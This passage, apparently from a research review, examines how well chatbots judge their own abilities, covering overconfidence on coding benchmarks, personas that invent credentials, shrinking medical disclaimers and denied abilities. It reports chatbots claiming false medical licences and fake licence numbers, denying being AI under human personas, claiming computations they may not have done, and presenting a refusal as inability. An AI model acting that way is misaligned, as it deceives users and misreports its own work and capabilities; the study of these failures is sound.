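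Part of the problem may be that models favour their own work. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but it also solved more of the tasks, so its patches may have deserved the higher ratings. Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by showing models identical answers and changing only who had supposedly written them. Six models were up to 26 percent more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own rather than the user's. Someone who wants a chatbot to judge a lesson plan it wrote may therefore get a more sober opinion by pasting the plan into a new conversation as her own.

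### The one underconfident reading

Kaddour and colleagues also asked models to predict their success when the work was 25, 50 and 75 percent complete. Claude Opus 4.5's average prediction fell from 58 to 37 to 17 percent. It succeeded 27 percent of the time, so the last average was 10 points too low, the only one in the study that underestimated success.

Claude's drop in confidence doesn't show that it had recognised its failures. Its confidence fell more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). AUROC at that stage was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Claude would have looked almost perfectly calibrated at some point between the second and third readings, because its average confidence fell from 37 to 17 percent and so passed its success rate of 27 percent.

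The fall also contradicts Barkan and colleagues' finding that Claude models grew more confident as they worked. The two studies used different Claude models and different tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the copy making the estimate was also told to look for signs of confusion, which tend to be common in unfinished work. Whether confidence rises or falls during a task may depend as much on how researchers ask as on how the work is going.

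### What faulty tests do to the result

All of this assumes the benchmark grades the work correctly. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If correct code fails a broken task, a model that predicted success wrongly looks overconfident.

The assumption kindest to the models is that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, that the benchmark recorded every one of them as a failure, and that the models had in fact solved them all. Each success rate then rises by 30 points:

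| Model | Forecast after review | Measured success | Success if all 30 count | Remaining overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% | 8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% | 4 points |

All three models are still overconfident, but Claude only by a small margin. The sample was random, so it could easily contain a larger share of broken tasks than the full set. Drawing 34 broken tasks instead of 30 would eliminate Claude's margin, and the chance of drawing at least 34 is about one in five if the true share is 30 percent.

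The assumption is also far too favorable to the models, because a model that fails at least half of the sound tasks is unlikely to have solved every broken one. Excluding the broken tasks is more natural. If the models had failed all 30, their success rates on the other 70 would be 50, 31 and 39 percent. They would then be overconfident by 23, 46 and 22 points, if their forecasts for those tasks were about average. Broken tests can also pass bad code, in which case the original figures are too favorable to the models.

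The results for forecasts made after looking for bugs are less robust. Under the generous assumption, GPT and Claude would have been underconfident by 4 and 10 points, respectively. Excluding the broken tasks, they would still be overconfident, by 11 and 8 points. So the finding that models overrate their finished work holds despite the benchmark's faults, but those faults make any estimate of how much correction the models need unreliable.

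Faulty marking makes discrimination look worse too. Suppose 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were really successes, with forecasts to match. Comparing them with the recorded successes would give about 0.5, and this would dilute the AUROC that the sound tasks produce, $A$:

$$\frac{35A + 30 \times 0.5}{65} = 0.58 \quad\Rightarrow\quad A \approx 0.65$$

The same calculation gives about 0.58 for Claude and 0.52 for Gemini. Both are still poor, but flaws in the benchmark could account for part of the models' apparent failure to detect their own errors.

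### People and chatbots before and after a task

Neither coding study tested people, so they can't show whether models are worse than people at predicting their own success. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to chatbots and volunteers. One task was to recognise 20 quick sketches, as in Pictionary. Another was to answer 22 trivia questions by choosing "more than" or "fewer than" a given number. After a short practice round with feedback, everyone predicted how many they would get right. After the task, they estimated how many they had got right.

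| Task and participant | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (of 20)** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **Trivia (of 22)** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
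| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognised about one of twenty sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognised fourteen. ChatGPT predicted its score on the sketches as accurately as people predicted theirs, but its estimates became less accurate with experience, while people's became more accurate.

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's summary of the study for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That is true of the sketches but not of the trivia, where both Claude models' estimates improved after the quiz and people's didn't. People lost so much confidence that they estimated scores below the 11 correct answers expected from tossing a coin. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident both before and after the quiz, making it one of the few models in this literature to underrate itself.

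Individual people were also less accurate than the human averages suggest. Their predictions for the trivia quiz averaged within half a question of the true score, but the typical person was off by 3.5 questions, with some guessing too high and others too low. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was off by about 2. People did no better than chance at telling which of their trivia answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.65 for Sonnet and 0.57 for ChatGPT. They reached 0.79 on the sketches, presumably because people notice more easily when they can't make out a drawing than when they have misjudged a statistic.

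Another quiz used 30 questions about an unnamed university, with answers that weren't online. ChatGPT-4o predicted it would get 22.7 right but got 16.3, barely more than chance. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got 22.9 right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 predicted 18.9 and got 19.3. Whether a chatbot overrated itself on this quiz therefore depended on the product, even though both were available in the same month.

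### Models released in 2026

The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them. There is little evidence so far on the newer models.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting two sets of tasks done by typing commands, such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2, a leading model that anyone can download and run, was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Two models small enough to run on a laptop were more overconfident, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but over 32 attempts GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

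*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a preliminary test of how models grade their own finished work. The models had to rebuild programs from scratch, given a working copy and the manual but not the code. They then scored their work from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their scores had little relation to how well they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several programs that actually scored below 50.

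Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores by more than 10 points. It predicted 86 for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. But when asked to rebuild the PHP programming language, it and GPT-5.6 Sol both predicted around 70 and actually scored 7 and 14.5, respectively.

One explanation for most of these results is that models' forecasts respond too little to difficulty, which makes them overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long reported the same pattern in people. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell from 42 percent on Suvarna and colleagues' easier set to 22 percent on their harder one, while its average forecast fell only from about 80 to about 63 percent. Claude Opus 5 did very well at rebuilding programs, so it had more room to guess too low than too high. On SWE-bench Pro, models succeeded about a quarter of the time, which left a lot of room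 to guess too high. The explanation can't account for Claude Opus 4.5's low forecasts at the 75 percent mark.

Lower overconfidence on a benchmark doesn't necessarily show that newer models have become more modest. A better model succeeds more often on the same benchmark, so its overconfidence could shrink even if it were no better at judging its own abilities. A fair comparison would choose tasks for each model so that all the models succeed equally often, as Barkan and colleagues did with their contracts.

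Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also indirectly tested how models compare themselves with professionals, though only on speed. In 4,100 separate sessions, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Neither model's estimates gave it an advantage on short tasks, but the advantage grew to roughly tenfold on long ones. Both models expected the human expert to be faster than AI agents at operating ordinary desktop software. Both also gave slightly shorter times for themselves than for other leading AI agents.

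The models usually overestimate how long they will take, so their predictions aren't simple boasts. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average for rebuilding programs and needed 17.5. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 and needed 85, but this isn't evidence of good calibration, because both models guessed much the same time whatever the task. Opus 4.8's usual guess happened to be close to its usual running time.

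The main timing experiments included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but these studies report success forecasts only from earlier models.

### From code and quizzes to classrooms and clinics

Some direct evidence in medicine comes from exams. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* had four AI systems rate their confidence in each answer, and counted 8 or more as high. The systems gave high ratings to between 88 and 94 percent of their wrong answers. GPT-4o rated its confidence as high for 232 of its 237 answers, and 67 of those 232 (29 percent) were wrong. Its error rate across all answers was 30 percent, so a nursing student would have gained little by trusting only the high-confidence ones.

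*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found much the same with American exam questions. The models reported more than 80 percent confidence whether their answers were right or wrong. But the internal probability each model assigned to its chosen answer tended to be higher when the answer was right. These probabilities therefore contained some information about the models' reliability that was missing from their stated confidence, but a patient using an ordinary chat window can't see them.

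All the models in the two exam studies are now old, and passing an exam is a small part of nursing. The studies also measure a model's confidence in an answer it has already given, whereas a hospital deciding what to buy needs a forecast of how well the model will perform.

Models' forecasts may be less reliable for professional work than for code. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' self-assessments predicted failure best on tasks that required retrieving or recognising a fact, and less well on tasks that required reasoning through several steps or combining information. They also worked better on objective tasks than on subjective ones. In teaching, for example, explaining why a pupil's fraction is wrong takes several steps, and judging whether she has understood is partly subjective.

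Among teaching tasks, essay marking would be the easiest to test in the same way as coding. A school could define success as a mark within one grade of an experienced teacher's, ask the chatbot to forecast its success on each essay, and calculate the same four scores. The school shouldn't reuse the SWE-bench Pro results, because they don't show whether the chatbot would overestimate or underestimate its marking. If it marks essays much better than it fixes software, it may well be underconfident.

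To learn whether a chatbot can spot distress, the school would have to ask it for separate forecasts of its accuracy on messages from children who need help. A chatbot that never flags anyone could forecast its high overall accuracy perfectly and still miss all of those children.

This method does not work for a whole job. A forecast of 70 percent is well calibrated if about 70 in 100 such forecasts come true, so checking it requires many attempts and an agreed definition of success. That is practical for software patches, because a computer can test a hundred of them in an afternoon. But to check a chatbot's claim that it has a 70 percent chance of replacing a teacher, someone would have to find many schools willing to let it try and then decide, perhaps a year later, in which of them it had succeeded.

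## False credentials, disclaimers and denied abilities

Chatbots also assess themselves without being asked. A chatbot that introduces itself as a psychiatrist is overclaiming, while one that says it can't list the side effects of ibuprofen is underclaiming if it knows them. The disclaimer "I am not a doctor" is harder to classify because it is true of every chatbot, however capable.

### The psychiatrist called Emilie

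On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, a website where people chat with fictional characters. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reports that a state investigator opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. One of them, Emilie, was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", according to Michigan Public (2026).

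The investigator told Emilie about feeling sad and empty. The chatbot allegedly mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it allegedly replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and licences in Britain and Pennsylvania, and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number.

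A user, not the company, created Emilie, and the character had more than 45,000 interactions by mid-April, according to the law firm Dechert's summary of the complaint. Some people presumably knew it was make-believe, so that figure doesn't show how many believed they were talking to a doctor. Emilie's claim to be licensed would be false even if the chatbot assessed depression well.

### How a persona produces a career

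A persona is a role assigned to a model in its instructions, such as "you are an experienced therapist". The model then writes whatever fits the role. If it is playing a doctor and a user asks where it trained, it may name a medical school. It may also make up a licence number, because real doctors have them.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) measured how often models drop an assigned role to say they are AI. Diep gave 16 freely downloadable models one of four professional personas, a plain "AI assistant" identity, or no instructions. He asked each model how it had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were and how it could justify its reliability. He never directly asked a model whether it was an AI. Another model checked the 19,200 replies for any acknowledgement of being an AI.

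| Instructions | Replies acknowledging an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

In reply to the first question, the "neurosurgeons" acknowledged being AI only 3.8 percent of the time. One claimed to have completed medical school and a six-year residency and to have performed thousands of operations over 25 years.

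The table doesn't count false credentials, because a reply can fail to mention that it comes from an AI without inventing a degree. It also can't show that models are more honest about finance than about surgery, because Diep tried only one wording for each role and the two differed in more than profession. The neurosurgeon's instructions mentioned renown, 25 years of experience and top medical centres, while the adviser's mentioned only helping hundreds of clients.

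The MASK benchmark tests for lying by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its neutral ones. An invented medical residency looks like a lie by this test, because these models almost always say they are AI when nothing pushes them to say otherwise. A model that follows its instructions may be in a similar position to an actor playing a surgeon, who isn't lying, but a theatre audience knows it is watching a play. Users who can't see the instructions may believe the story, and whoever wrote the instructions knows it is false.

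Diep then changed the neurosurgeon's instructions. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised acknowledgement from 22.7 to only 26.2 percent, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6 percent. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4 percent. So the models could describe themselves accurately without giving up the role, but most needed specific permission. The effect of that permission ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of almost 90. Model size had no significant correlation with acknowledgement, so choosing a larger model wasn't a reliable remedy either.

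Asking a chatbot directly whether it is an AI may not get an honest answer when its instructions demand a human character. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI. If the true disclosure rate had been above 1 percent, at least one disclosure would very probably have appeared. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the scam study tested a romantic persona rather than a professional one.

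### Claims of work not done

The chatbot posing as a neurosurgeon with thousands of operations is also claiming work it never did. A chatbot can make a smaller false claim about its work without adopting a persona. For example, it could tell a teacher that it checked thirty essays against her mark scheme when it had compared only the first few, and still give her plausible marks for all thirty.

In one informal test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to multiply large numbers by hand. They often gave the correct product immediately and said they had worked it out mentally, but showed no steps. The tester couldn't tell whether they had secretly run a program. Checking that an answer is correct therefore won't reveal whether the model has given a false account of its method.

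Claiming work that was never done differs from overrating work that exists, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the programs it rebuilt. To catch such a claim, someone needs a record of what the system did, such as which files it opened, and an ordinary user often doesn't have one.

### What the law forbids

California has restricted medical titles since 1980, but its law explicitly applied only to people and corporations that misrepresented themselves, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). It did not explicitly cover a chatbot that called itself a nurse. On 11 October 2025, the governor approved a bill to close this gap, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025).

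AB 489 applies the existing ban on falsely implying a health care licence to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that does so "in its advertising or functionality" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). "Functionality" matters because a company could advertise a harmless companion that calls itself a psychiatrist only once the conversation starts. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists a new enforcement code among the steps needed to implement the law.

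The law covers health professions, so a different rule would be needed to prohibit a chatbot from posing as a solicitor or a teacher. It also concerns licences rather than skill. If a company says its chatbot is more accurate than most GPs, without using a professional title, it is making a claim about skill, which needs a trial to check.

A 2025 Illinois law restricts the use of AI in therapy, so a company can't comply merely by removing the word "therapist".

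Pennsylvania's suit relies on the older offence of practising medicine unlawfully. The state wants a court order to stop Character.AI's characters from posing as licensed professionals and giving medical advice. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* calls it the first such action announced by a governor. The complaint does not prove that the character Emilie said what the state alleges, but its legal theory matters to other companies because it would hold operators responsible for what their chatbots say in a role.

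A disclaimer may not be a sufficient defence. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says federal and state authorities are paying more attention to whether disclaimers work. A notice that characters are fictional is hard to reconcile with a character that gives users its licence number.

### How often chatbots say they are not doctors

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 models, three times each. They counted a reply as having a disclaimer if the model said it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor didn't count. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for 2022 models to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

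The fall is real but less steady than those four numbers suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. Of the nine models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash used disclaimers in 57.2 percent of its replies, and the other eight averaged

$$\frac{9 \times 7.5 - 57.2}{8} \approx 1.3 \text{ percent}$$

Most developers had therefore almost stopped by 2024.

The bigger problem is that the study's average disclaimer rate for medical images in 2025, 1.05 percent, is hard to reconcile with its results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash used disclaimers for 26.9 percent of mammograms, 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and 26.0 percent of skin photographs, while the other three models from that year were at or near zero. A simple average of the four is about 10 percent.

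More recent figures come from Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*. They wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient, and collected 35,055 replies from 41 models. Only 11 percent contained a disclaimer, while 85 percent recommended consulting a professional. (The second figure may be too high. In a sample that people also checked, they found such advice in 74 percent of replies and the automatic judge found it in 85 percent.)

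Flathers and colleagues see no clear pattern across generations. Within several developers' ranges, though, newer models use far fewer disclaimers than some older ones. These are the rates for cases written as if by the patient:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus, 91% | Qwen 3.8 Max, 4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, 56% | Grok 4.6, 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 31% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 1% |
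| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, 27% | Kimi K3, 1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 2% | Claude Opus 5, 3% |

The result depends on which models are paired. Qwen3-8B, which is older than Qwen 3.5 Plus, had a rate of only 8 percent, so Alibaba's rate rose before it fell.

Rates from different studies are barely comparable. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* examined 908 replies from four models and reports that under 1 percent had neither a disclaimer nor a referral. Sharma and colleagues counted no disclaimers from Grok 3, one of those four models. Both results can be right, because a reply containing only "see your doctor" counts as a referral but not as a disclaimer.

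Definitions don't explain every difference between studies. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, GPT-4o said in 96.9 percent of replies that it couldn't give a formal diagnosis or medical advice. Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1 or 2 percent for OpenAI's late-2024 models on chest X-rays and skin photographs. The wording of the questions and the version of the model may account for the gap.

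In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 included a health disclaimer in every text answer about low back pain but in none of its answers about images. Flathers and colleagues, who used GPT-5 without a system prompt, found no disclaimers. A user can't infer much about how a chatbot will respond from a disclaimer rate measured on different questions or through a different product.

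### Information, protection or habit

There is some evidence that disclaimers carry information. In Sharma and colleagues' study, models used them more often for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34 percent of mammograms overall and 52 percent of the most suspicious ones. Models also gave more explicit and urgent referrals as patients' questions became more urgent. Flathers and colleagues found referrals in 95 percent of replies to patients and relatives but only 66 percent of replies to clinicians. Patients have more need of a referral because they usually can't prescribe drugs themselves, as a psychiatrist can.

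A warning about the quality of advice should appear more often when the advice is bad. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) looked for this link by asking each chatbot about ten eye problems, five times each. They judged half of ChatGPT's answers and 38 percent of DeepSeek's potentially harmful.

DeepSeek's disclaimers did not indicate which of its answers were potentially harmful. All five of its answers about a scratched cornea had a disclaimer and were potentially harmful. Its five answers about sudden double vision were also all potentially harmful, but none had a disclaimer. All five about dry eye had one, and none was potentially harmful. Across the ten problems, the correlation between disclaimers and potential harm was about −0.1 for DeepSeek and −0.5 for ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's potentially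 harmful answers were, if anything, more common where it gave fewer disclaimers. Ten problems are too few to establish that pattern, but the results don't support the idea that a disclaimer marks a risky answer.

Legal protection is the second explanation for disclaimers, and OpenAI lists it among the aims of its Model Spec. GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 80.7 percent of its mental health replies and 0.3 percent of its replies about drug safety and interactions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that company policies may prioritise emotionally sensitive subjects, although a wrong answer about mixing two drugs can also be fatal. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers in two languages, classes disclaimers as "liability hedging" and scores them from 1 (none) to 5 ("disclaimer-saturated"). The label reflects how the benchmark's designers see disclaimers and isn't evidence of why a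 company wanted them.

Protection seems unlikely to be the main purpose of the sentence, since OpenAI's newest models dropped it just as regulators took an interest. The company might reply that its terms of use and the constant advice to see a professional provide the same protection.

The third explanation is that the sentence is a habit from training. It appeared in 87 percent of Qwen 3.5 Plus's replies even when the user was a clinician, but in none of Qwen 3.8 Max's. A change that large between versions looks more like a decision about style than a gain in medical skill. *NodeSyn* (2026), a method for producing test questions, has a separate category for replies that include "I'm an AI, not a doctor" and then give exact doses of a diarrhoea drug. The disclaimer in such replies doesn't limit the advice.

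Chatbots seem to say they are "not a doctor" mostly out of habit, though developers may have trained them to do it for legal reasons. Referrals are more informative than these disclaimers, at least about what the user should do next.

### Whether fewer disclaimers mean better calibration

Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between how accurately models read medical images and how often they included disclaimers. This could be because disclaimers were an honest signal of weakness and became less necessary as models improved, or because developers made models more accurate and, for unrelated reasons, less wordy.

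Calibration depends on whether the warnings fall on the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives bad advice 20 percent of the time and attaches a disclaimer to 91 percent of its replies. Even if every bad reply has one, the chance that a reply with a disclaimer is bad is only

$$\frac{0.20}{0.91} \approx 22 \text{ percent}$$

If a model with the same error rate never disclaims, the reader's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong stays at 20 percent. Removing a near-universal disclaimer can therefore do almost no harm to calibration, but it doesn't improve it either. A model that disclaimed only on its bad answers would be far more useful than either of these models, and removing its disclaimers would be a serious loss.

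The opposite reading is that models now overclaim by leaving out disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues reasonably argue that people may mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved, and that even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional advice. They want every medical reply to include a disclaimer suited to how serious the case is.

However, a chatbot can leave out "I'm not a doctor" without claiming to be one. GPT-5.6 Sol never used the sentence in Flathers and colleagues' tests, yet it referred nearly every patient and relative to a professional. It is also unclear how much warnings influence readers. Diep cites a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative style increased people's trust, and warning them beforehand about possible inaccuracies didn't reduce it.

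The decline in disclaimers is therefore weak evidence for either reading, and looks mostly like a change in style. Leaving out a disclaimer matters more when the user has some reason to think a person is answering, as Emilie's "patients" did.

### Abilities that chatbots deny

Some chatbots go beyond a disclaimer and decline the task. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) prints several systems' answers to a question about the side effects of ibuprofen. Gemini said it was "not able to provide" information about the side effects of specific drugs and recommended a professional, while GPT-5 listed stomach discomfort, nausea and dizziness. These effects are widely listed in leaflets and on websites, so Gemini almost certainly had the information. If so, it presented a rule against answering as an inability to answer. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

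Counts of refusals don't separate caution from inability. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* reports that one model declined 102 of 250 neurosurgery exam questions with images, while another attempted them all. The first model may have been right to decline, if it would have got those questions wrong. The article's main subject is a filter on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which detects requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter's decision isn't a self-assessment, but a user who doesn't notice the switch could judge Fable's medical knowledge by Opus's answer.

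A model's replies can also hide an ability without denying it. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked models an open question about what to recommend, the models suggested it in 92 percent of replies to clinicians but only 18 percent of replies to patients. The share for patients rose to 79 percent when they asked specifically about medication. Holding back a prescription drug may be good judgement, but a patient who asked only the open question could underestimate how much the chatbot can tell them about drugs.

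*Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) tested whether models stick to their own account of what they can't do. Five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, each wrote 450 tasks they classed as feasible and 450 they classed as infeasible for reasons such as lack of expertise, missing context or malicious intent. Each model was then given 400 of its own tasks from each group and could either answer or declare the task infeasible.

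The abstract says that GPT-4o and Mistral Large were unsure of their capabilities "more than 80% of the time". But in the results, 80 percent is their highest rate of agreement between the two stages, which means they contradicted themselves at least 20 percent of the time.

To see the direction of the contradictions, Kale and Nadadur compared two rates. Let $O$ be the share of supposedly feasible tasks that the model later declared infeasible, and $C$ the share of supposedly infeasible tasks that it later answered:

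$$\text{balance} = \frac{O - C}{\max(O, C)}$$

When the model wrote the tasks, a positive balance suggests overclaiming and a negative one suggests underclaiming. The overall balance was 0.90 for tasks that tested expertise and computing limits, −0.35 for tasks that depended on context and −0.38 for ambiguous tasks. The models overstated their skills, but they also answered vague questions that they had said nobody could answer.

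The measure exaggerates small differences. A model that never answered an infeasible task would score 1 whether it backed out of 2 percent or 60 percent of its feasible ones. GPT-4o scored 1 on expertise, although its two stages agreed on 88 percent of those tasks. The researchers also counted a task as feasible whenever the model gave a conclusive answer, right or wrong. Some of the apparent underclaiming could therefore come from models that sensibly judged a task to be beyond them and then bluffed an answer.

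All five models date from 2024, and there is little evidence on later ones. The informal multiplication test included Claude Opus 4.5. Claude put its chance of correctly multiplying two nine-digit numbers at about 0.1 percent when asked only for its confidence, and at 15 to 25 percent when told it would also have to do the multiplication. It solved four of a set of twelve problems of increasing length, then gave up and called the rest essentially impossible. When instructed to attempt every problem and check it by a second method, it solved all twelve, but still put its chances on the longest ones below 1 percent.

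The tester ran each version four times and threw out the odd result, which makes the findings look more consistent than they were. The low forecasts may also have referred to a quick attempt, while the success came from long, careful working. The test does suggest that "I can't" sometimes means "I won't get there the way I'd normally do it", and that a user can find out by insisting. Insisting is safe for multiplication because the user can check the answer with a calculator, but a patient who insists until a chatbot stops refusing has no similarly simple way to check what it says.

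## Comparing the answers with measured professional work

Researchers can check a chatbot's claims about professional work against four main kinds of results: exams, single work tasks, whole projects, and trials with real pupils, patients or clients. Each kind is usually closer to the job than the one before, but also more expensive and slower to produce, so the strongest evidence is often about models that companies have already replaced.

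### From exam questions to real clients

How capable a model looks can depend heavily on the kind of test. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three models the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 did best, answering 74 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. In a separate test on 101 cases, it was about 98 percent accurate at extracting details such as filing deadlines and fees. But when it had to write a judgment on a new case, it scored 37 out of 100, below the pass mark of 50. The examiners would have disqualified it anyway for fundamental errors.

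A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 could have correctly claimed that it answered most questions about procurement law and extracted the facts of a case almost perfectly, but the Chamber would not have learned from either claim that the chatbot's judgments were unusable.

Exams also cover only a small part of most jobs. *Self-building benchmarks*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, describes an attempt to have language models write practical exams for tasks in finance and business, management, and computing and mathematics. Only 149 of the tasks, or 7 percent, suited a text-only exam without tools. Thirteen models took the exams, and the leading ones had median scores of 65 to 79 percent. They were particularly weak at manipulating data and at financial calculations. The models might be better or worse at the other 93 percent of the tasks, which the exams left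 out.

Single work tasks are more realistic because the model gets a brief and has to produce something a colleague could use, but someone else has already decided what needs doing and gathered the material. Whole projects are longer and require the model to make several parts fit together, but they usually leave out the conversation in which a client changes her mind.

A trial with real pupils can include all of this and measure whether they learned anything, rather than whether an expert liked the explanation. But its result also depends on the school, the pupils and how the teachers used the software, so it may not hold elsewhere.

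### Single tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task has a request, files to work from, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same field compared unlabeled deliverables from a model and a human expert. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average.

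The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1 led in 2025 with 47.6 percent. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure for the later GPT-5.2 as 74.9 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, has since run GDPval tasks on newer models. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60, which is a difference in efficiency rather than quality.

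The tasks behind GPT-5.2's score of 74.9 percent cover only part of a professional's work, so the score doesn't mean that the model can do three-quarters of the job. OpenAI chose occupations in which at least 60 percent of the tasks are digital, and teaching isn't among them. OpenAI also left out manual work, communication between people, and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. The prompts spell out the context, too. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 percent of their length, removing hints such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

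Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, cover far more occupations, including teaching. They took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the database behind the exposure scores, and had 41 models attempt them rather than relying on raters' guesses about whether AI would help. People with experience of the work then rated the replies from 1 to 9, as a manager might. A 7 meant the reply met the minimum standard without editing, an 8 meant it matched the work of an average worker, and a 9 meant it was better.

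Across all models, 60 percent of replies scored at least 7, about 50 percent at least 8, and 27 percent the maximum of 9. The share scoring at least 7 was 61.0 percent for education and library work, 64.9 percent for doctors, nurses and similar professions, and 49.8 percent for legal work, the lowest of any group.

These averages include small and old models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. But if a user wanted success 80 percent of the time, the estimates never supported giving the models tasks longer than about five minutes.

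The 61 percent for education also covers only part of teachers' work. GPT-4 first screened out tasks on which it predicted a language model would save less than 10 percent of the time needed, which presumably removed most of the supervision of children. The prompts contained all the information the models needed, and the researchers asked for replies of no more than 700 words.

### Whole projects

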